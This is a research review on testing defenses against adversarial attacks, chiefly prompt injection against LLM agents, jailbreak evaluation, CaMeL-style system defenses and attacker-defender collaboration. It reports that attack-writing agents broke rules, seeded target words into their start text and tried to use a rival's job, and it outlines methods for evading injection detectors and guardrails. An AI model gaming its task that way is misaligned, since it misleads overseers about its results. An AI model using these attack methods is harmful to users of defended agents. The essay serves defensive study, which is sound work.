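The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. People solved all 29, and the search solved 69%. The comparison favors people, because a scenario counted as solved if anyone solved it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, whereas the search had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them solved 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two solved fewer than the program. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help the search considerably. A crowd is still useful for testing a defense, because it found attacks in the nine or so scenarios where the program found none.

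### Eight defenses for agents

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defenses, each more than half the time, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They worked with two small open models and gave the attacker full access to the model and the defense. They started with 100 fixed injections and used gradients to find a string of characters that made each one work better.

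The researchers adapted their method to each kind of defense. To beat a detector, they searched for a string that both misled the agent and looked harmless to the detector. A detector trained to catch injections had caught 61% of the original ones, but it caught only 1% of the new ones on one model and 10% on the other. Another defense paraphrases outside text to scramble such strings. To attack it, they found a string that worked on the agent, then a second string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first. A third defense flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, so they used a method that builds more natural sentences.

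Some attacks succeeded more often against a defended agent than the original injections had against an undefended one, which was 56% of the time on the first model. The original injections had no optimized string, so this doesn't mean the defenses made the agents more vulnerable. The models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and outsiders lack the access to most commercial models that these gradient attacks need. But the larger study found the same pattern with much stronger models, mostly without using gradients.

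### Why language models are harder to test

An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no such clear definition. People without special expertise struggle to judge whether bomb-making instructions would work. It is also unclear what should count as an attack, since anyone can get a model to produce a harmful text by asking it to repeat one. Zhan and colleagues note that prompt injection is easier to score because the agent either carries out the attacker's action or doesn't.

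Automated search is also weaker, because no program finds attacks on text as reliably as PGD finds them on images. Many successful jailbreaks rely on role-play, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to express as a number for a program to maximize. A designer who runs only a standard program against a language model therefore learns less than one who runs PGD against an image classifier.

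Since people can't read every answer, researchers often have another language model grade them. Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong:

- Some graders count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to an attacker.
- A successful attack may fool the grader as well as the target, so that the test records a failure.
- A defense may contain a filter much like the grader. In the extreme case a defense could run the same grader on its own output and block whatever the grader dislikes, and it would get a perfect score by definition.

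Attack programs exploit bad scoring too. In Nasr and colleagues' study, the model attacking StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defense. The team then checked all of its attacks by hand. Even the contest's automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

A test that allows only one attempt also greatly understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on their first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time within fifteen rounds. They could see the earlier responses and change tactics, but some of the increase would have come from repetition alone. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, fifteen attempts give a 14% chance of at least one success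 (1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14). Averages can hide particular weaknesses. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4.

### AI agents as attackers

If experts who can design adaptive attacks are scarce, AI agents might do some of their work. Carlini and colleagues tested this in AutoAdvExBench, on defenses against adversarial examples. Some defenses are written like homework exercises, with clean code that isolates the problem, and others are researchers' published code. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses.

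An agent's score on the exercises poorly predicted how it did on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, and the newer Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence of what later models can do.

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had an agent write attack algorithms instead of attacking one defense at a time. They gave the agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 published attacks on language models. The agent wrote a new algorithm, ran it and looked at the result, then repeated this about a hundred times. The algorithms need white-box access to the target model.

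The first target was an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 dangerous requests that the agent had not seen during development, its best algorithm got past the screen 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. The second target was the larger version of MetaSecAlign. The agent had developed its algorithm for this target on three unrelated models, by trying to make them output random sequences of words, but it still succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests. The best published method succeeded in 82% of them, even after the researchers had tuned its settings automatically.

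The agents mostly combined parts of existing attacks and adjusted their settings, much as Yao and colleagues' program had done for image defenses in 2021. New ideas were rare and mostly about how to restart a stalled search. Agents that started with one published attack instead of 33 did far worse. *Claudini* suggests that its setup was partly to blame, because agents had to run a whole attack before learning anything from it. The paper argues that any new defense should at least survive attacks of this kind.

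That seems a reasonable minimum, provided someone watches the agents. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it began using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. Its score improved on the practice cases but not on the held-out ones. An agent based on GPT-5.5 found that it could put the words it was supposed to elicit into the starting text, a shortcut the researchers excluded from the main comparison. In another run, an agent noticed a rival's job on the same computers and tried to build on its solutions. The researchers stopped that run and resumed it from an earlier point.

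### Limiting what an agent can do

The twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* are all meant either to detect malicious text or to make a model ignore it. Another approach is to assume that some injections will fool the model and to limit the damage they can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls defenses of this kind system-level, because they enforce security outside the language model. The best known is CaMeL, which a team including Carlini and Florian Tramèr published in 2025.

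*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works. One language model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails, web pages and other outside text, but has no tools and can only return values such as a name or a date. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the planner's program. It tags every value with where it came from and who may see it, and before each action it checks whether a policy allows it.

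Suppose a user asks an agent to send some minutes to the address in Anna's last email. The planner's steps are to find the email, extract the address and send the minutes. An attacker who controls the email can't add a step, because the planner never reads it, but can still get the second model to return the wrong address. The tag shows that the address came from an email, and a policy can forbid sending private documents to such an address. But that policy would also block honest requests like this one, where the user wanted the agent to take the address from the email.

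CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same model undefended, and that no attack within their threat model succeeded. Nasr and colleagues didn't test it. They explained that attacks on such a defense would inevitably fail in most of their scenarios, because its plan doesn't depend on outside text, and that such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks. The explanation is reasonable, but five of the fourteen researchers had also helped design CaMeL, so an independent test would have been useful.

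Several groups ran tests in 2026. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, attacked ten defenses with a language model that proposed an injection, learned how often it had worked and improved it, for six rounds. They had themselves helped design three of the ten: PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, attacks on PIGuard rose from 0% with AgentDojo's standard injection to 28%, and attacks on DataFilter, another filter, from 13% to 33%. Defenses that limit actions did better:

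- DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against an initial plan, went from 2.6% to 6.4%. One of its parts is a language model that looks for conflicting instructions, and Ma and colleagues think this is its weak point.
- Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, allowed 7.7% of the adaptive attacks.
- CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's ordinary performance more than any other defense.

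The filters were weakest when the user left the choice of action to the outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An injection can be one more item on that list. Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 54% of the time on such requests, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. Attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time for every kind of request.

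These attacks were much weaker than the ones in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacker didn't know which defense was in use and had six rounds instead of up to 800 queries. The results for PIGuard give some idea of the difference. Nasr and colleagues got past it 71% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Ma and colleagues got past it 4.6% of the time with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the low rates for CaMeL and Progent are encouraging, but they don't show what an attacker who had studied those defenses could do.

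*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of Progent's most likely weak point, the language model that updates its rules. The researchers, who work for a company that builds security tools of this type, tried to persuade that model to permit the malicious action. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that their more polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They used one attack template and one small model, so this is weak evidence that Progent is robust.

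The loss of usefulness from these defenses is better established. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, such as logging in with a code that arrives by email. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded on any of the four main models, but the agents also completed none of the tasks. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defense, 30% with DRIFT and 7% with Progent. The attacks were static, and Li and colleagues call them relatively weak, so the results are mainly about usefulness. The CaMeL result also shows that a 0% attack success rate is not enough to judge a defense by, since an agent that does nothing would achieve it too.

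Much of CaMeL's protection depends on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with the policy checks off, and 138 of 141 injections in one group of tests got through. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Without the checks, even the separation between plan and data sometimes failed. For example, when the planner was asked to follow the instructions in a file, it wrote a program that would carry out any instructions the file contained.

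Adapting the idea to other kinds of agents creates new openings:

- An agent that operates a computer screen has to find the right button, and outside text can influence where it looks. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack of this type on a version of CaMeL, which leaves the plan intact and aims to make the agent click on the wrong thing.
- When several agents work together, one agent's planner may receive another agent's output as if it were a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows how an injection can spread this way.
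- *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent for agents that run commands on a computer. Neither reduced attacks measurably on five models. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, which left out much of the original CaMeL.

CaMeL's original design also has gaps. It isn't meant to stop an injection that only makes a summary misleading, because no action is involved. Its designers demonstrated two ways information could leak without passing through the tagged values. According to Narisetty and colleagues, nobody had yet tested this class of defenses with the kind of systematic adaptive evaluation that broke the earlier ones.

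### Guardrails credited with a model's refusals

A stronger attack can show that a defense is weak, but not which part of a system stopped the attacks that failed. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) examined guardrails, which are separate models that screen a message before the main model sees it. The main model has also learned to refuse harmful requests, so if a system refuses 90 out of 100 of them, the guardrail may have stopped anywhere from none to all 90.

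The two are easy to count separately. A guardrail that blocks a message returns a fixed refusal and the main model never answers, so no refusal can come from both. The guardrail's share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{guardrail blocks}}{\text{guardrail blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

Zhang and colleagues measured this for one text guardrail, WildGuard, placed in front of two open models that accept text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

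| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first case the attacker wrote the request plainly but sent it as a picture. A text guardrail never receives pictures, so it blocked none, harmful or harmless. In another test, the system refused 91 of 100 such requests with a text guardrail and all 100 with one that could read images. The text guardrail had blocked none of them, so the model itself had refused the 91, whereas the guardrail that read images had blocked 99. With a model that tended to answer such requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, about as often with either of two text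 guardrails, and 2% of the time with the one that read images.

The third case can't happen outside a laboratory. The attacker disguises the request, for instance as a programming puzzle, but the test program gives the guardrail the original request from the benchmark's files. Attack success is then 1%, compared with 25–48% when the guardrail checks what the attacker sent. A better disguise would not expose this mistake, because the guardrail never receives the disguised request. For a different defense, which rechecks answers to messages with images, the same correction reduced the largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3, too small to distinguish from chance.

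A defense can also get credit for the model's own behavior in other tests. In the AutoDojo tests, the standard injection succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so every defense added to that model looked nearly perfect. Researchers can avoid this by always reporting the result for the undefended model.

The guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented, since the main model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. A system whose guardrail blocks nothing can still be safe if the main model refuses reliably.

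Zhang and colleagues traced the third case to the published test code, which stores each request in a single field and so can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. They found the same flaw in four other published test programs and in the benchmark itself. A researcher who copies such code exactly will repeat the error without noticing.

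## How have attackers and defenders worked together, and what keeps them apart?

Many of the mistakes described so far were found only because an attacker read a published paper and then rebuilt or downloaded the defense. Attackers and defenders have also met earlier or worked together more closely, in six ways.

| Form of contact | Who does what, and when | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before publication | Attackers show the designers a finished attack | The attackers misread the defense or broke its threat model |
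| Help with code | One side gives the other its program before or during the test | Someone tests a poor copy of the other side's work |
| Shared guidelines | People from both sides write testing advice for future defenses | Errors that many designers make |
| A designer joins the audit | Someone who built a defense helps attack it | The original test had a fault that outsiders might overlook |
| An attacker joins the design | Someone who has broken defenses helps build one | The design relies on an idea that has already failed |
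| Open contest | Independent teams submit attacks and defenses, which the organizers run against each other | The designers tested only against weak attacks |

### Notice before publication and help with code

Before publishing their 2020 audit, Tramèr and colleagues offered the thirteen teams whose defenses they had attacked the code or adversarial examples to check, and twelve confirmed the results. Designers also supplied code and trained models and commented on early drafts. The auditors followed responsible disclosure, the custom in computer security of telling the affected party about a weakness and waiting a reasonable time before going public. They didn't believe any working product relied on these defenses, so the main benefit was that the people who knew each defense best could check the attack.

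Code and conversation both helped the auditors with one of the detectors, which counts how many steps an attack would need to change an image's label. The auditors noticed that in the designers' results, projected gradient descent (PGD) had succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss and over 32% of the time with another, though the two rates usually differ by a few percentage points at most. They found the cause in the code, where the designers' PGD left out the sign function. The size of each step therefore depended on the size of the gradient, which could be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier was confident than when it was unsure.

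The designers' paper never defined PGD, and the auditors could easily have taken the omission for a bug, but the designers told them it was intentional. The auditors therefore attacked the defense as its designers had meant it to work, and reduced its accuracy to zero without triggering the detector. They thought the usual version of PGD would probably have made a better detector.

Designers can also put their reservations on record by discussing a defense with its attackers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attackers thank six people for discussing their defenses. One of those defenses rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones, and a footnote reports its designers' comment that it might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how it rebuilt the image.

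Contact between attackers and defenders works less well when they can't agree on what the defense is. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced its apparent strength to a bug in the test code. The designers had wrongly applied BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Removing it took a one-line change and reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to zero.

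Carlini (2024) reports in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the designers then sent him a new version, saying the code they had released was incomplete. The new version had a component that their paper didn't describe. This time BPDA was missing where the attack needed it, and adding it broke the defense again. The designers said they had another fix. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks without getting the code or a description, and then appealed to the conference's program chairs, which didn't help either. He published his account in early May. The designers sent a third version later that month, with far larger changes, and he broke it by disabling one line.

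This is Carlini's account of the disagreement. He reports that the designers thought the missing details weren't fundamental to their method and wouldn't fit in a conference paper. He replies that a component is essential if the defense fails without it, which is hard to dispute. If the designers had specified which version of the code and model their paper described, there would have been only one defense to test.

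### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with at least two people whose defenses he had helped break. Ian Goodfellow was one of the four designers of thermometer encoding, and Nicolas Papernot had helped design defensive distillation. But another coauthor, Aleksander Mądry, had seen his adversarial training survive the 2018 audit.

Several members of the group had worked on both attacks and defenses, including Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber, and Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack. Carlini and colleagues listed the authors by how much each had contributed to the text. They put the source files online and invited other researchers to improve them, so the list of authors could grow.

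Designers and reviewers can use shared advice to catch a common error before anyone needs to attack the defense. Sabre's paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. No classifier can do that, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same gray square, and with ten possible digits the classifier can then be right only about 10% of the time. The 2019 guidelines contain this gray-square example.

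The paper also reported that Sabre was more accurate under attack (94%) than without one (83%). According to Carlini, the designers explained that their defense removes noise from the image. He replied that an attacker would then do better to leave the image unchanged, so the attacks in the paper must have been extremely weak. A paper at the previous year's conference had reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time even when pixel values could change by 2.5 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Reviewers could have caught both mistakes without running any code.

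### Designers who audit and attackers who design

No designer of the thirteen defenses helped write the 2020 audit, but other designers have helped test their own defenses. Angelo Sotgiu helped retest his own detector with automatic indicators in 2021, and in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Chawin Sitawarin helped attack StruQ, a defense against prompt injection that he had helped design. A designer knows how the original test was run and what it left out, but also has a reputation to protect. There is no sign that either man went easy on his own work, since both defenses failed almost completely.

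David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the audits of 2016, 2017 and 2018 with Carlini, his doctoral student, and later helped design the defense StruQ. Carlini and Tramèr likewise helped design CaMeL. Someone with that background should be able to keep a team from repeating an old mistake, but can't guarantee that nobody will find a new attack. But when experienced attackers join a design team, fewer people are left to test the result from outside.

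### The 2017 contest

In an open contest, the two sides don't need to trust each other or even talk. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes one that the AI research group Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017, the conference now called NeurIPS. Teams submitted programs in three tracks, and the final round had 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label, 65 that aimed for a particular wrong label, and 107 defended classifiers. The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images, then ran the defenses on the altered images. An attack could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255, with the limit chosen at random for each batch of 100 images.

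They ranked each defense *d* by its average accuracy over all attacks, and after the contest they also computed its accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|A|N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\right] \qquad \text{worst} = \frac{1}{N}\min_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\right]$$

*A* is the set of attacks, *I*ₖ is one of the *N* images and *y*ₖ is its correct label. The square brackets equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A defense that resists 99 attacks perfectly and fails completely against the hundredth has an average accuracy of 99% and a worst-case accuracy of 0%.

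| Defense | Rank | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The organizers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The defense in 24th place would have won on the worst-case score. That score is more relevant to security, since a real attacker would use whatever works. It still overstates the defense's robustness, because an attacker can also choose a different method for each image.

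Because the opposing teams want to win, a contest like this can expose weaknesses in defenses that their designers tested only against weak attacks. Kurakin and colleagues considered it less conclusive than a proof but much more realistic than a designer's own test. But the attackers had to fool classifiers they knew nothing about and couldn't query. TSAIL's winning defense used a neural network to remove the attacker's changes from the image. The organizers noted that defenses of this type had failed against attackers who knew about them. The runner-up relied on randomization, and one of the team's members, Cihang Xie, also helped design random resizing and padding, one of the defenses that failed in the 2018 audit.

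TSAIL, a group mostly from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks, so the contest's best attackers were also its best defenders by average score. TSAIL's members wrote the report with the organizers and several other successful teams, so it is also a joint paper.

### Why designers seldom invite an attack

Carlini's 2020 essay on the thirteen broken defenses gives three reasons why conferences keep accepting defenses that don't work. Defenses are hard to test, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Qualified reviewers are scarce, so a few papers will always reach people who can't judge the tests. Designers also have little to gain from a thorough test, because if they spend six months building a defense and then break it, the result is negative and probably unpublishable.

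Carlini thinks people test badly because good attacks take time, and they tend to spend their limited time on work that reviewers demand. He doesn't accuse anyone of doing it on purpose. He also blames reviewers for expecting too much. In his experience, they reject papers that promise protection only against a restricted attacker and accept papers that claim strong results against every attacker, even though those claims are nearly always wrong.

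These incentives also discourage cooperation. A designer who invites a good attacker to test a defense before publication may lose the paper if the attack succeeds. The attacker may lose one too, since a defense that is never published can't be the subject of a published attack. When the defense is a commercial product, threats like those the music industry made against Edward Felten's team are a further deterrent.

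But people who re-test defenses don't seem to be well rewarded either. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that researchers posted one paper re-testing earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Five years later Carlini thought hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could have broken a defense like Sabre, and was surprised that dozens weren't racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense from a top security conference before he did. More people may not be trying partly because many researchers have moved on to language models, a shift Rando and colleagues describe.

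### More attacks than defenses

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the field as a whole favors attacks. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The difference was much greater at security conferences and journals (189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, or 2.1 to 1) than at AI ones (332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1). Several leading machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR, had slightly more defense papers than attack papers.

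The overall ratio of attack to defense papers depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defenses. One review, about black-box attacks, contributes 172 of those attacks and 5 of the defenses, and without it the totals are close to even, at 615 and 558. Leaving out a review of mathematically guaranteed defenses instead would raise the ratio to 1.9. The contrast between security and AI venues is more interesting, although it comes from the same reviews and could also change with a different selection.

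Zhang suggests several reasons for the imbalance. The inventor of an attack may choose favorable conditions, while reviewers expect a defense to work on many models, against attackers who adapt, and without making the model less useful. University laboratories can often demonstrate a weakness, but fixing it may require new hardware or changes to a whole product. Companies often keep good protections private, so the published record may make defense look more neglected than it is.

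Zhang found that the gap between attacks and defenses widened between 2017 and 2022. Zhang also considers whether this imbalance is healthy, because researchers have to understand a threat before they can defend against it. That is plausible for new kinds of systems, but one would then expect the gap to narrow as a field matures.

None of this shows how common joint work is. Zhang labeled each paper by its main contribution and excluded those without a clear one. A joint paper that mostly breaks a defense would count as an attack, and an evenly balanced one would be left out. The attack count also combines new attacks with re-tests of old defenses, so it can be high even though few people re-test defenses.

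### Researchers and companies

Some defenders don't publish because they protect a company's product. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that academic work often has little to do with these defenders' problems. Their team included people from universities, Meta and the security company Norton. They examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. In 89% of these papers the researchers tested only neural networks, and in 80% they used standard benchmarks.

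In Facebook's spam filter, a classifier is only one part of a large system, and a spammer may not find out whether a post was blocked until much later, if at all. A research paper might instead assume that a single classifier accepts or blocks each post and that the spammer sees the result at once. Criminals also have easier methods than calculating gradients. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why he should give priority to adversarial examples when many other, more common attacks already get past detectors.

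A company engineer may therefore see little point in working with someone who attacks image classifiers, however good the attacks are. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to include the attacker's costs in their threat models and to collaborate more with companies. They also call for a "just culture" around releasing code. The term comes from aviation safety and describes a workplace where people can admit honest mistakes without fear of punishment.

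### Glaze and Nightshade

Sometimes attackers and defenders cooperate on the technical work but still disagree about whether the defense should exist. Artists use Glaze, a program from a University of Chicago team led by Ben Zhao, to make their work harder to imitate. It slightly changes a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade, from the same team, is meant to damage generators trained on pictures without permission.

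In both cases the artist alters an image to fool a model, and the "attacker" is whoever tries to undo the change. This makes the labels "attacker" and "defender" hard to apply consistently. Zhang, for example, classifies tools that protect people from face recognition as attacks.

The Glaze team has received several reports of weaknesses. Spawning, a company that lets artists opt out of AI training, said in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it seemed to have bypassed Glaze and was sharing its findings with the developers. The team has also tested other people's attacks. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS attackers' own code and found that it had little effect for artists whose work the generator hadn't already learned well. Sharing code can help show that an attack is weaker than its inventors believed.

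In 2024 Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, released *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Their most effective attack, noisy upscaling, adds a large amount of random noise to a protected picture and then has a diffusion model fill in the details. They told the Glaze team before publishing, and the team thanked them for the warning and their rigorous testing. The team had first written its own version of the attack. When the attackers sent their code, the team acknowledged that the original produced better pictures, so without that code it would have underestimated the attack.

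The two groups still described the results differently. Hönig and colleagues reported that Glaze 2.0 changed pictures more visibly than the earlier version but protected them no better, and that noisy upscaling still allowed almost perfect imitation. They had only the public program, did not know its settings, and tested version 2.0 on one artist who draws in a cartoon style. The Glaze team found that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and "some impact" on version 2.0, but often badly degraded faces and textures. These findings are easier to reconcile because the team also said that cartoons and other pictures with smooth, flat colors were the most vulnerable.

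The team prepared an update, Glaze 2.1, for release on the day of its reply. It said the update gave stronger protection, and it planned a more thorough revision. Artists could then treat their pictures again, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy with the old protection can keep it until a good enough attack appears.

The Glaze team says its critics believe that nobody should release a tool that might be broken later, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. This is an opponent's summary, and the title of the critics' paper claims only that such tools aren't reliable. The team answers that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are imperfect too, and people are better off with them. It also argues that artists suffer harm every day, and that most of them understand they will have to keep updating their protection.

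The comparison with virus scanners is only partly convincing. An update to a scanner protects the user's computer from then on, but an update to Glaze can't protect pictures an imitator already has. This doesn't make Glaze harmful, because an artist who would have put the pictures online anyway loses only some image quality and the time spent applying it if the protection fails. An artist who published them only because of Glaze may lose a lot more. Whether Glaze does more harm than good therefore depends on how many artists are in each position, which can't be learned by breaking the software. The argument applies less to Nightshade, which isn't meant to protect a particular artist's style and wasn't among the tools that noisy upscaling was reported to defeat.

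## Does joint work make the findings more reliable?

The argument for joint work is that testing a defense together combines the attackers' desire to break it with the designers' knowledge of where it might be weak. Designers test their own defenses too gently, because a successful attack would leave them without a paper. Attackers want to succeed but know less about how the system works.

### Do designers test gently to protect their papers?

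The claim about motive comes largely from Carlini's 2020 essay, but the essay also supports the simpler explanation that designers lack skill. Many of the thirteen teams audited that year knew that earlier defenses had only made the gradient hard to follow, and argued at length that their own did not. According to Carlini, all of them were wrong. Teams trying to avoid bad news would be unlikely to have drawn attention to the problem.

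The errors alone don't show whether an evaluator was inexperienced or wanted the defense to look good. Almost any mistake in an attack makes the defense look stronger, so either kind of evaluator would report accuracy that is too high.

An experienced attacker brings both skill and motive, so joint work could help whether defenders' own tests are weak for lack of skill or lack of motive. The cause matters more for other remedies. For example, conference organizers could promise to publish a defense regardless of the test results, which would remove the reason to test gently but wouldn't teach anyone how to attack.

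### Do attackers know too little?

Attackers usually know enough about a published defense to test it without its designers' help. One defense, published in 2020, plants traps in a neural network that attack algorithms fall into, so that a detector can recognize the result. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes how an outsider got past it within two and a half hours of first looking at the code, using ordinary gradient descent with a well-chosen loss. The attacker recorded every keystroke and said that this was not an unusual amount of time.

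The designers' knowledge has mattered when the paper or code was incomplete, as with Sabre. Joint work should therefore improve reliability most when a system is private or badly documented, and least when anyone can download it.

### Does a joint team keep both advantages?

Supporters of joint research expect each side to examine the other's work critically. The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes Ceci and colleagues (2025), who argue that each side's strong motive to test the other's predictions should raise confidence in their joint conclusions.

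Whether joint work makes the findings more reliable depends on what the two sides have agreed to publish. An attacker who joins a paper proposing a defense will share the credit if the defense works, and so has the same reason as its designers to stop testing early. In a paper that tests an existing defense, the attacker still benefits from breaking it. Sotgiu and Sitawarin, who helped attack their own defenses, don't seem to have softened the results. But if a team dropped an embarrassing result, there would be no paper to examine, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often that happens.

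Joint teams can also choose easy questions, even when everyone acts in good faith. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one part of a joint project by rival theorists, explains that rivals who look for an experiment about which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing something peripheral to all of them. Attackers and defenders could similarly settle on a threat model that both accept but that leaves out the most dangerous attacks.

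Outsiders broke nearly all of the defenses in the four audits, so joint authorship is not necessary for finding weaknesses. It might help researchers find them before publication, or prevent arguments about whether the attackers tested the right thing. These benefits are real, but smaller than one would expect from the original argument.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested whether defenses survive longer when attackers are among their authors. Zhang counted attack and defense papers but didn't sort them by who wrote them.

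Thermometer encoding and StruQ each had an experienced attacker among their designers and still failed completely. CaMeL had at least two and has held up so far, but few people have tested it with strong adaptive attacks. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such defenses hold up.

Comparing only how long defenses last would be misleading, because popular defenses get attacked more. Suppose a serious attack succeeds 20% of the time against defenses with an attacker among the authors and 50% of the time against others. If a joint defense comes from a well-known team and five groups try to break it in its first year, it has a 33% chance of surviving (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An ordinary defense that only one group attacks has a 50% chance, so it would be more likely to last the year even though it is weaker.

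A fairer study would have one team spend the same number of hours attacking each defense, without knowing who designed it, and measure how far accuracy fell below the published figure. But strong design teams probably find it easier to recruit good attackers, and their defenses might have been better even without that help. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to recruit designers who hadn't finished testing their defenses and assign an experienced attacker to a random half of them. A separate team would then attack all the defenses. The researchers would also need to count the defenses that designers abandoned, because joint work is partly meant to stop bad defenses before publication.

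Such a study would be large by the standards of the field. If the final attackers broke 80% of the ordinary defenses and 50% of the joint ones, the researchers would need about 39 defenses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues set out to build the largest collection of such defenses in any one paper. They searched preprints automatically, checked the candidates by hand, and got the code for 40 of them to work.

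### Adversarial collaboration in psychology

Psychologists have more experience with rivals testing a claim together, which they call adversarial collaboration. The rivals agree on an experiment beforehand, and a neutral arbiter often runs it. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) describe a well-known example in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given people a description of Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

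$$P(A \cap B) \le P(A)$$

Kahneman thought people made the error because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the error disappeared when researchers asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. Where it remained, he blamed the word "and." Some people might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues." He proposed "bank tellers and are feminists" instead, expecting this wording to remove the error. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted the error would persist.

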